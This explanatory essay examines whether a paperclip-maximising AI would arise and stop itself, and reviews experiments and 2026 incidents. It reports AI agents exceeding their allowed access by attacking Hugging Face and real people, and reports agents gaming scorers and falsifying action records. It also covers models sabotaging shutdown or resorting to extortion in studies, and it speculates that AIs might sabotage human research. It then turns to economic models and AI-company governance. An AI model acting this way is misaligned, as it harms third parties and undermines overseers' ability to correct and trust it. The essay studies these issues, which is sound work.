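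The different versions show what led the agents to take shortcuts. Telling them that success was critical made no difference, but blocking the honest route raised the number of runs with shortcuts from 4 to 37 out of 210. With that route blocked in the budget task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Agents used the shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when the rules allowed it but it no longer helped than when it did help.

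This is evidence for a modest form of instrumental convergence, because the agents used forbidden means more often when those means were useful, but it isn't evidence of a plan to gain power. The researchers found no coherent strategy against the user, and in most of the cases they confirmed from the records, the agent had tried the official route first. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, reminding the models of the policy cut the behaviour from 13 of 18 runs to four.

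The agents had often read the rule they broke. *ManagerBench* (2025) found something similar with harm. Models mostly agreed with people about which of two options was more harmful, yet many still chose the harmful one to meet an operational goal. This supports the reply, to people who expect a clever machine to see what we meant, that it may well see that and still act otherwise.

### The Hugging Face incident

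In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents in an OpenAI test attacked a company unrelated to their task. The test, ExploitGym, measures hacking ability by giving an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden code as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards and did not intend the agents to have general internet access or to communicate with one another. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

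The agents set up a shared message board, then broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, and into parts of OpenAI's own research network. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. An internal research model that OpenAI had not planned to release carried out most of the attack, though some GPT-5.6 Sol agents joined in.

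OpenAI traces the attack mainly to agents trying to cheat by looking for solutions elsewhere. METR concluded that the agents were trying less to steal answers than to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of their tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and the agents had found a way to produce the required code without solving them. They expected the scorer to check how they had got the code, so they kept looking for a way to make their answers pass. The scorer didn't check this, so they could have submitted the code days earlier, and the attack didn't raise their scores.

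The agents behaved much like Bostrom's machine that has already made its million paperclips but keeps using resources to make sure of the number. They had what they needed but were not certain it would count, and the task did not penalise further effort.

When Dario Amodei called for slower AI development that September, he said that the agents had acted as "a fanatically devoted collective". Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* reports that he was referring to their attacks on targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The agents' records support much of this description. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Others stopped reasoning about their own tasks and gathered access and passwords that might be useful to the whole group. One hesitated because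 the attack would cause unauthorised harm, then continued when another agent posted a message to go ahead.

"Fanatically" overstates how the group as a whole behaved. Some agents read the board, described the activity as unethical and declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The agents that did take part also got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. METR warns that its analysis of the records had to rely heavily on AI tools, which were often unreliable, and that its data missed a small part of the activity.

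No one had given the agents the goal of attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI found that increasingly elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had then reinforced it. This fits the version of the paperclip story in which a tendency forms during training without anyone choosing it. It also suggests that the OLMo result is only partly reassuring, because reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect when cheating earns a reward. But the behaviour depended strongly on the setting. In a later test, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software.

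### The same behaviour in other tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

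Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not independent events. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access, turned off the developers' filters against hacking, and given no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, but agents also took such actions in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI could not tell when the main agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it believed the situation was fictional.

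The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies. Almost everything known about these cases comes from tests or internal use, where developers look for such behaviour and often remove the safeguards that customers' versions have, so the cases are a poor guide to how often ordinary users would meet the problem. This limitation matters less for a danger that Yudkowsky expects to begin inside a research laboratory.

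After pausing some of its training, OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed off-limits targets in the simulated environment as bait. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went for those targets in 56 per cent of runs. Astra went for them in none of its runs and still solved some of the tasks honestly.

The difference is large and consistent with the fall in cheating on SWE-Bench Pro. The tendency dropped from 56 per cent to zero even though Astra is the better hacker of the two models, so it is not an unavoidable result of greater ability. But OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, and it had increased training against cheating and against persisting with impossible tasks. Astra may have learned to stay within its limits generally, or only in situations that resemble this one. It might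 also have recognised that the bait was part of a test. The result alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Resisting correction

The evidence is weakest for the third prediction. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which models often sabotaged a shutdown while working through simple mathematics problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda re-examined the set-up and found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of the behaviour. A model told both to finish its problems and to allow itself to be shut down has to guess which instruction takes priority. If clearer instructions remove most of the resistance, a wish to survive is a poor explanation for it.

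Aengus Lynch and colleagues found more dramatic behaviour in their 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. They placed models in fictional companies where they faced threats such as replacement, and some models resorted to extortion, leaked information or refused instructions. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that the models' behaviour also changed when the experimenters altered cues about whether the situation was a test. In such scenarios, a model that has read many stories about threatened machines may role-play, continuing the story it seems to be in, and its behaviour is then weaker evidence of what it would do in a real office. A model that acts out a story with real tools can still do real damage, but its behaviour would be harder to predict from the theory of instrumental goals.

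Two of the office tasks in *Instrumental Choices* tested a less dramatic form of resistance. In one, agents could tamper with controls that would soon end a training run. In the other, they could tamper with controls that would soon shut down the computer they were using. Some did, especially in the second task, but there they needed the computer to finish an assigned analysis. Bostrom's argument gives the same reason for avoiding shutdown. That reason doesn't require a fear of death, and it applies only until the analysis is done.

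In the Hugging Face incident, agents tried to hide what they had done. METR found that they had researched ways to alter the records of their actions, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications. The agents were trying to get past a scorer, not to stop OpenAI from retraining them. But false records would still make it harder for OpenAI to notice that a model needed correcting.

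Astra again did better in a test of how models react when an automatic reviewer blocks one of their actions. The model could stop, look for a safer method or try to get around the reviewer, and OpenAI reports that Astra never tried to get around it. This is encouraging, but accepting a blocked command is less significant than accepting the loss of a goal. An agent will also comply if it expects resistance to fail, as the factory example showed.

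### From a task to a lasting goal

None of these experiments found a goal that persists from one task to the next, as a paperclip maximiser's would. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether models fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by acting without any consistent goal. They ran the same tasks repeatedly and separated consistent errors from errors that varied between attempts. A paperclip maximiser would make mostly consistent errors. In all the tasks and frontier models they measured, the share of errors that varied grew as models spent longer reasoning and acting.

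This is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of the Hugging Face agents, which reasoned for a very long time and kept working for days. The message board may explain part of the difference, because an erratic agent could leave a useful discovery there and others could build on it after the first had drifted off task or finished its run. In the AISI incident, too, later agents found and used accounts and instructions left by an earlier one. A project can therefore outlast every agent working on it, even if none has a lasting goal. Still, activity on the Hugging Face board fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended.

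Researchers have observed AI systems pursuing the measure of a task instead of the task itself, breaking rules they had read, and gathering access and allies that nobody had offered them. They have also seen agents hide their actions from a scorer and deceive people outside the test. It is still an extrapolation to say that a system will hold one final goal across all its tasks, that it will defend that goal against its makers, or that it could win if it did. Gulf News quotes Amodei's fear that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could be capable of "taking over the entire internet". That is a forecast about ability, and a swarm might do this while still trying to pass a test, without having any lasting goal.

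## Would a paperclip maximiser stop its own research into stronger AI?

The economist Joshua Gans thinks a paperclip maximiser might stop improving itself early, because a stronger AI would threaten it just as it threatens humans. In the classic story, it continues until nobody can stop it. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) turns Gans's idea into an economic model. Gans reissued the paper through the US National Bureau of Economic Research in 2018, and the journal AI & Society published it in 2026.

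### A world where the strong take from the weak

In the February 2018 version, Gans borrows the idea of a "jungle economy" from the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. In a jungle economy, a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns, whereas most economic models assume that people trade because both sides gain. Taking uses up no resources, and weaker agents cannot band together.

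Humans in the model range in strength from 0 to 1. There is one AI, which wants paperclips and starts with no strength at all. It can spend resources on better technology, such as a way of making paperclips from wood, or on becoming stronger. If it reaches strength y, it gains

R(y) − c(y)

where R(y) is everything owned by people weaker than y, and c(y) is the cost of reaching that strength. The AI takes the whole world's resources if it never has enough paperclips and if each increase in strength brings in more than it costs. It must also pay for each increase out of what it has already taken, so the very first one has to be free. Gans notes that philosophers usually imagine the machine starting by persuading people or trading with them.

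Suppose humans own 100 units of resources, spread evenly, and reaching strength y uses 40y² units. Even as y approaches 1, extra strength brings in resources at a rate of 100 and uses them at a rate of only 80, so the AI goes all the way to y = 1. It takes 100 units, uses 40 on strength and makes paperclips from the other 60. If reaching strength y uses 100y² units instead, the AI does best at y = ½, where it takes 50 units and uses 25 on strength. The stronger half of humanity then keeps all its resources, although the AI's goal is the same as before.

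### Why the machine might hold back

So far the AI has bought strength as it might buy a tool. Gans then assumes that it can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with narrower goals, and that becoming stronger requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. The reasoning is that specialists learn faster than generalists. Events now happen in this order:

1. A human switches on the paperclip AI.
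2. The paperclip AI decides whether to switch on a research AI, which would improve its technology, or a power AI, which would gather strength.
3. Any AI it has switched on does its work and may switch on others.
4. The strongest agent takes what it wants.

The paperclip AI works backwards from the last step. Gans says that a maker has a control problem when its creation has different interests, is stronger than the maker, and wants more than the maker and everyone weaker own together. The maker then loses everything. A human who switches on a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is in this position, and the paperclip AI would be too if it switched on a power AI.

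Suppose the paperclip AI can earn 5 units of resources by trade and make a tonne of paperclips from each. A research AI would double that output to 10 tonnes but could not take anything by force. A power AI could seize the world's 100 units, but it would use them to gather more power, and the paperclip AI would make no paperclips. The paperclip AI therefore switches on only the research AI, which has the same reason not to switch on a power AI. The paperclip AI becomes excellent at making paperclips but still has to buy its materials, and Gans concludes that its existence cannot make humans worse off.

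The paperclip AI might try to build a power AI whose goal was to hand over whatever power it seized. Gans replies that the power AI would have no further purpose once it had finished, but could never be sure that it had finished. If there was any chance that the paperclip AI would need more power, the power AI would keep gathering it, using resources that the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips. Bostrom makes the same kind of argument about a machine that keeps recounting its million paperclips.

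### How sure must the machine be?

Gans explained the idea less formally in a Digitopoly blog post, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017). He wrote that the paperclip AI would have to be "100 percent certain" of keeping control before it built anything stronger. Readers in an online discussion of the paper objected that a maximiser doesn't need certainty, because the potential gain is so large.

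The example supports them. If the power AI has a probability p of handing over a net 60 tonnes, switching it on yields 60p tonnes on average, against 10 for holding back. Switching it on is therefore better when p is above one in six. In Bostrom's story the prize is a large part of the universe. If it were 60 million tonnes, any chance above one in six million would justify switching the AI on. A large enough prize outweighs the risk of a disobedient successor, just as it outweighed a fixed penalty for interfering with the off switch.

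Gans's result therefore holds only if the machine is almost sure of losing or has a more modest goal. An AI whose goal was only 8 tonnes of paperclips could make them with the research AI's help and would gain nothing by gambling, but the machine people fear has no such limit.

One reader added that a human who is unsure how to build a safe AI can leave the job to somebody with similar values, but a paperclip maximiser cannot, because nobody else will build a machine to maximise paperclips. It therefore has a reason to build a successor eventually, but not straight away. If more research would raise its chance of keeping control from 50 to 99 per cent, waiting would nearly double the expected number of paperclips, provided nothing happened to the machine in the meantime.

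### Does a stronger AI have to want something else?

Gans did not claim to know whether an AI could become stronger while keeping its original goal. In a column for general readers, Gans granted that catastrophe might follow if AIs could "just do it", without rewriting themselves, or could solve the control problem with perfect confidence. Gans also warned of a greater danger, which the argument does not cover, that a human might deliberately build an AI to acquire power and the AI might succeed.

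The assumption about specialists is questionable. Dividing up work is a reason to give AIs different skills, but a specialist in gaining power could still have paperclips as its final goal. If it wanted paperclips as much as the AI that built it did, and didn't care who made them, the two would have no conflict of interest. Gans's critics thought this would be easy to arrange, because the paperclip AI could copy the code for its goal, while humans have no such code for their values. One reply was that the code for a machine's goal may not be in a separate part that could be copied into another machine.

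The legal scholar Peter Salib gives that reply a firmer basis in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), which considers both of Gans's assumptions contestable and tries to reach a similar conclusion without them. Suppose training rewards an AI for making paperclips, but it comes to value bending metal into paperclips. It then trains a successor with the same rewards, and the successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. Paperclip production rises, but the older AI now has a rival that will use up its metal on something the older AI regards as worthless. The older AI could copy the rewards, but it couldn't pick out its actual goal, which is scattered through billions of numbers in its network that it can't read any better than its makers can.

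Some readers asked why the AI couldn't retrain itself instead of building a successor. Retraining could change its goal in the same way, so the AI would have reason to avoid that too.

The AI could avoid training by making millions of exact copies of itself. Salib replies that training usually rewards an AI for what it does itself, so its goal might be to maximise the metal that *it* bends, and each copy would then be a competitor. That may be true of some systems, but the paperclip maximiser wants paperclips whoever makes them. Salib also warns that large groups can behave in ways their members never intended, as corporations and governments do. Still, the Hugging Face agents achieved a lot by working together, and enough copies of one AI might gain a lot of power without building a more intelligent AI.

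Faster hardware is another route. Salib considers it fairly low-risk for the AI, but notes that it might require something as conspicuous as a semiconductor factory, which would give people a chance to intervene.

elifland and niplav, in *Successor alignment*, an entry on a forum for alignment researchers, give the general difficulty its name: an AI has to ensure that a more capable successor is aligned with it. The AI could attempt this gradually. The essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that human-level AIs might begin with a successor only slightly more capable than themselves, which they could still trust. The essay is about AIs that people hope to rely on, but a paperclip maximiser could use the same method. If it took a hundred small steps, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of losing the goal, it would have a 37 per cent chance of still wanting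 paperclips at the end. That is well above the one in six that made the gamble worthwhile.

### A pause at human level

Salib expects AIs to see the danger before they can remove it. An AI that can improve itself must already understand that it has goals and that a better version might pursue them differently, which is enough to recognise the risk. Making the successor safe is harder, since there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than one that also has the right goals. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". People would then have a chance to solve alignment first.

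The prediction depends on AIs having lasting goals that a successor could threaten. An AI that wants only to finish its present task loses nothing if the task is to build its replacement, and experiments so far have found no goal that persists from one task to the next. Salib sets aside AI tools that have no awareness of their own goals, but calls their use by humans to improve AI a serious danger. In 2024 he judged that GPT-4 was not yet very good at machine-learning research. AI systems now do a growing share of that research at the leading companies. The lack of a lasting goal is reassuring in other ways, but it removes this reason for an AI to stop such research.

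Gans's model also leaves out rivals, since its only other AIs are those the paperclip AI has chosen to allow. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that someone else will soon build a stronger AI and take everything. Holding back then yields an average of 1 tonne instead of 10. If building first would keep the rival out, the paperclip AI should build whenever its chance of getting the 60 tonnes is above one in sixty. One online critic expected AIs to reason this way, and to persuade themselves that their safety methods were good enough because that belief would let them continue their work. The critic allowed that more capable AIs should also be better at judging whether the danger was real.

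Salib is more hopeful about cooperation, because the AIs able to improve themselves might be few at first, some might be copies of one another, and they might be able to inspect one another's code to check a promise. AIs that had given up their own research might also corrupt human researchers' data, put bugs in their code or damage their hardware to prevent them from building a stronger AI.

### Charging the machine for harm

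Gans relies on the threat that a successor would pose to the machine. Another economic approach would make the machine pay for the harm it does. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) treats many stories of destructive AI as examples of externalities, which are costs that one party's actions impose on others. A factory that pollutes a river without paying for the damage will pollute too much, and a paperclip maximiser ignores the cost to humanity in the same way.

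One remedy is a tax equal to the damage. Another is a fixed number of permits, each allowing one unit of harm, which agents can use or sell. Ng and colleagues also describe a payment rule that works without an authority that knows the right price. Every agent reports how much it values each possible outcome, the system chooses the outcome with the highest total value, and each agent pays

(the most the others could have had without it) − (what the others actually get)

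If humans value the world's steel at 100 and the paperclip AI values it at 60, humans keep the steel and the AI pays nothing. If the AI values it at 150, it gets the steel and pays 100. Each agent does best by reporting its value honestly, because its report affects what it pays only by changing who gets the steel.

The rule is weak in the second case because a machine that always wants more paperclips could value the steel more than all of humanity does, and would then get it. Pricing restrains the machine only if it cannot bid more than it owns and paying uses up something it needs to make paperclips.

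A tax also needs a central authority with enough information to set the price and enough power to enforce payment, as Ng and colleagues point out. Permits remove the need to set a price, but someone must still limit their number and detect and punish harm done without one. In a jungle economy, an AI stronger than the authority would take the steel and keep its money. Pricing could therefore restrain an AI while it was weaker than the authority, and might make it less profitable to become stronger, but it could not control an AI that was already stronger.

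Gans suggests that a weak AI might want such rules to last, because property rights would protect it from stronger AIs. His paperclip AI is a developer that stops a line of research after recognising a danger to itself. It stops only for the sake of its paperclips, and continues all research that doesn't threaten them.

The human who switched on the paperclip maximiser faced the same control problem and went ahead anyway. Gans assumes this, writing in the blog post that "we all agree some human will do" it. The machine in his model understands the danger perfectly, has no competitors and would lose everything as soon as it built a stronger AI, whereas a human developer may doubt the danger, expect a rival to go ahead anyway, or hope to make a fortune before anything goes wrong. When Gans later modelled human developers, in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence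 Beast?*, even well-meaning ones could not minimise the harm from for-profit firms' products.

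## Does a company's own interest tell it to stop?

A company with no rivals can stop without losing its place. Its owners and managers also seem to have an obvious reason to stop if its product might kill them. Several well-known scientists have argued that the paperclip story is absurd because nobody would knowingly build a machine that kills its maker.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made this argument in *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He called the scenario "self-refuting" because it requires people who are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing how it works. His advice about a doomsday computer that nobody could switch off was "Don't build one." He expected engineers to develop AI as they develop other technology, in small steps and with tests before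 use.

Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador took a similar view. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, their article in Scientific American, argues mainly that AI has no instinct to dominate because it did not evolve. In the online exchange that followed (preserved on a forum as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*), LeCun wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared this to building cars without brakes.

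Stuart Russell replied that Facebook had already given a very powerful system the wrong objective. LeCun had mentioned that the company no longer tried to maximise clicks, and Russell asked why it had stopped if the objective had been a good one. The case also partly supports LeCun, since Facebook noticed the problem and changed the objective. But it could do so only because its software did not resist the change, whereas a paperclip maximiser would. Another participant, Richard Mallah, pointed to the strong incentive to sell AI before it is safe enough. Yoshua Bengio, also a leading AI researcher, thought the two sides might differ mostly in how much risk they would accept. He thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell might not.

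Bengio identified the weakness in Pinker's argument. Hardly anyone would build a machine that was certain to kill them, but a developer faces a risk of death rather than a certainty, and people accept some risk for a large enough reward. Testing first is sensible, but the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. Pinker also wrote that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence, but several large companies now aim to build it.

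### The company as a paperclip maximiser

Two science-fiction writers argued in December 2017 that corporations are already dangerous maximisers. Ted Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* starts from Elon Musk's version of the story, in which a strawberry-picking AI covers the Earth with strawberry fields. The AI lacks what Chiang calls "insight", the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. The people who run corporations have that ability, but Chiang argues that capitalism does not reward them for using it and teaches them to let the market decide what is good.

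Charles Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Germany. Whether they make beer or electric cars, they share the implicit goal of bringing in revenue, because a company without money goes bust or becomes part of a bigger one. Sometimes they pursue this goal by changing their surroundings, such as when car makers lobby for laws that favour cars over trams. A chief executive can shape a company to some extent, but the company can replace one who damages it.

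The comparison works well as an account of instrumental goals. Almost any plan a company has requires money, so a warning that threatens its income is an obstacle to almost all of its plans. This is true even without rivals. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is likely to spend its first years on the stock market asking investors for patience while it burns through billions of dollars. A company in that position could run out of money during a long pause.

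The comparison is much weaker as a description of how companies decide. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, replying to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), agreed that corporations and superintelligent machines are both non-human "optimizers", but warned against taking the likeness too far. Bostrom had written in 2003 that corporations are "not sufficiently integrated to count as 'intellects'" and do much worse than a single person at many things. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*, corporations are strong examples of collective intelligence, but Bostrom's term "collective superintelligence" refers to something far more powerful than any existing human group.

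This lack of unity gives people several ways to stop a company. Its owners may disagree about what they want, and its staff can refuse an order, warn the public or resign, whereas no part of a paperclip maximiser wants anything except paperclips. Courts can fine a company or break it up, and legislators can change what is profitable. LeCun argued in the debate that societies have long used law to correct the aims of corporations. He admitted that this "occasionally fails" and thought the failures a more immediate threat to humanity than AI. Companies can also lobby against laws that would restrain them. Still, people can change the rules that a company's pursuit of profit depends on, including the one that limits how much its owners can lose.

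### A company cannot lose more than it owns

Under limited liability, shareholders are not personally responsible for a company's debts. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the offer price of Anthropic's shares as $83. Someone who bought one share at that price can lose at most $83, however much harm the company does.

The company itself can lose no more than it owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls anyone who cannot fully pay what a court says they owe "judgment proof". If a company with $1 million causes $50 million of damage, it pays only $1 million. The threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent the other $49 million of damage, so it will tend to take too little care.

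Consider an AI project with these invented figures:

| Outcome | Probability | Result for the company | Result for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 95% | gains $400 billion | no change |
| Disaster | 5% | loses all $100 billion it is worth | lose $100 trillion |
| Average | | gains $375 billion | lose $5 trillion |

The company expects to gain $375 billion, but if we count everyone's losses, the expected result is a loss of more than $4.6 trillion. A court order to pay for all the damage would not change the company's calculation, because the disaster would already cost it everything it has.

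A company that aims only to make money on average should go ahead unless the risk of disaster is above 80 per cent. If everyone's losses are counted, the limit is about 0.4 per cent. Between those two figures, going ahead makes the company money on average but makes the world poorer.

A company does have some reason to be careful. If a safety measure would lower the risk from 5 to 3 per cent, the company would pay up to $10 billion for it, since it would be 2 percentage points more likely to gain $400 billion and keep its $100 billion. The same measure is worth about $2 trillion to the world as a whole. So a company can sincerely spend billions on safety and still spend far too little. A company can also spend too little on preventing smaller harms when it expects to pay for them late or not at all, as economists have argued about DuPont's use of a toxic chemical in making Teflon.

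*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines two remedies. A government can forbid a risky activity to anyone who owns too little to pay for the harm, or it can require insurance. In the example, a fair premium is 5 per cent of the sum insured, so cover of $7.5 trillion would cost $375 billion and wipe out the company's expected gain. Insurance could therefore deter the project without covering the full $100 trillion. But no insurer could pay even $7.5 trillion, and if everyone died, nobody would be left to make a claim. An insurer that expected the disaster to bankrupt it might also charge too little. Shavell found that compulsory insurance tends to reduce risk when insurers can see how careful their customers are, but can weaken the incentive to be careful when they cannot. An insurer would find it hard to judge the safety of an AI that its own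 makers don't fully understand.

The figures leave out what the public would gain from a successful project. If success were worth about $4.9 trillion to customers and others, the project would break even for the world as a whole. That sum is less than a twentieth of annual world output. If the benefits were spread widely, even a large risk of a very costly disaster might therefore be worth taking, though this is harder to argue for a risk of extinction.

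### What the executive stands to lose

An executive can't limit the loss of her own life as shareholders limit their losses. Let p be the probability that the project kills her, G the value she places on its success and L the value she places on staying alive. Going ahead brings her an average gain of (1 − p)G and an average loss of pL, so she should stop if

p > G/(G + L)

If an executive values staying alive nineteen times as much as success, she should stop at any risk above 5 per cent. If she values it four times as much, the limit is 20 per cent. The same formula gives the company a limit of 80 per cent, because it stands to gain $400 billion or lose $100 billion. Most people value their lives far more than a successful project, so fear of death should usually make an executive more cautious than fear of bankruptcy makes a company.

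This is the best version of Pinker's argument, but her self-interest protects other people only when she shares their danger. An AI-assisted attack on another country's power stations might kill a million strangers and leave her unharmed. Even when everyone would die together, the formula counts only her own death, or a few deaths if she includes her family, rather than eight billion. G can also be very large, since it may include fame, the hope of ending poverty, or a cure for a disease that would otherwise kill her. Bostrom's 2003 paper listed an indefinite lifespan among the things a superintelligence could offer, and someone who believes that may think stopping also puts her life at risk.

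### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction would be acceptable if everyone's gains and losses counted. In the simpler of the paper's two models, each year of using AI raises consumption by a rate g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. It is best to continue until

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, c. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6.

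Suppose that g is 10 per cent and δ is 1 per cent. Another year of AI adds 10 per cent to consumption, but it also brings a 1 per cent chance of losing something worth six times consumption, which is an expected loss of 6 per cent. The gain is larger, so people should continue. If δ is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 12 per cent and they should stop at once. Jones stresses that both risk figures are made up, but they show how a small disagreement about the danger can lead one person to want decades of rapid progress and another to want none.

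As people become richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, and v rises. How fast it rises depends on the utility function, which relates people's well-being to their consumption. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. At a yearly risk of 1 per cent, it is then best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists often assume that each doubling adds less well-being than the last, so that well-being approaches a ceiling. They measure how sharply it levels off with a number γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When γ is 2, it is best to stop after four and a half years, with people 57 per cent richer and a total risk of 4 per cent.

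The second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble when people first switch the AI on. It also allows for an AI that halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones calculated the highest risk of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth a year | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
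| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because people are already fairly close to the maximum well-being that wealth can provide. The prospect of a longer life justifies far more risk, because extra years don't lose their value as extra possessions do. Someone who could live twice as long might reasonably accept up to a 50 per cent chance of dying now.

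Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether the AI lengthens lives. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, discounting future benefits less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lives stay the same length. If the AI also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because many future generations would enjoy the longer lives too.

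Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and accepts that many people would disagree. The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer, which a company without rivals could do. In the second model, halving the death rate saves about 0.5 per cent of the population each year. If a year's delay lowered the risk of extinction by 2 percentage points, it would save about four times as many of the people now alive as would die because of it, leaving aside the lost growth. A high acceptable risk is therefore a reason to take the gamble eventually, but not while the company can still reduce the danger with little sacrifice.

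Jones's figures also apply to a decision made on everyone's behalf. A company receives only part of the benefit from longer lives and bears only a tiny part of the harm from extinction, so it may stop too late. It may also stop too early if it cannot charge for most of the good it does.

### Who may order a stop?

In a 1970 essay, the economist Milton Friedman argued that executives work for a company's owners and should make as much money for them as they can within the law and ethical custom. Taken strictly, this shareholder-value view would require an executive to go ahead with the project in the example unless law or ethical custom forbade it.

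Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in 2017 that companies should serve shareholders' welfare, which includes their ethical concerns as well as their wealth. Friedman's view works if owners who object to a harm can use their dividends to repair it. But it is often much cheaper for a company not to pollute a river than for its shareholders to clean it up, and shareholders could not use dividends to reverse an extinction. Hart and Zingales therefore wanted shareholders to vote on such choices.

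A shareholder vote might not stop the project either. If the $100 trillion loss fell equally on eight billion people, each would lose $12,500 in a disaster. At a 5 per cent risk, that is an average loss of $625. The company's expected gain is $3.75 for every dollar it is worth, so anyone with more than about $167 of its shares would, on average, gain more than they lost. The shareholders would vote to stop only if they feared for their lives or cared what happened to other people.

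Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, this status protects its directors from investor lawsuits if they put AI safety ahead of shareholder value. The status permits them to stop but does not oblige them to. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that the company's listing documents leave it "wiggle room" and that pressure for profits will test its promise.

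Anthropic also keeps most of the power to choose its directors away from ordinary shareholders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members include the former central banker Ben Bernanke, elects four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a single special share that gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the general vote, enough to elect the other three. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's version of a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the trust can stop company decisions, but calls the trust opaque. Shortly before the listing, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust's governing agreement was not public, and presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

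The trustees could therefore replace most of the board if the directors ignored a grave danger, but the trustees would first have to learn of the danger. The listing in November 2026 made a pause easier to afford. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. The listing also brought in owners with an interest in continued growth. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of shares, and Google bought about $10 billion. These owners have little formal power to prevent a pause, but a company has reasons to listen to its shareholders when it needs equipment and finance from them.

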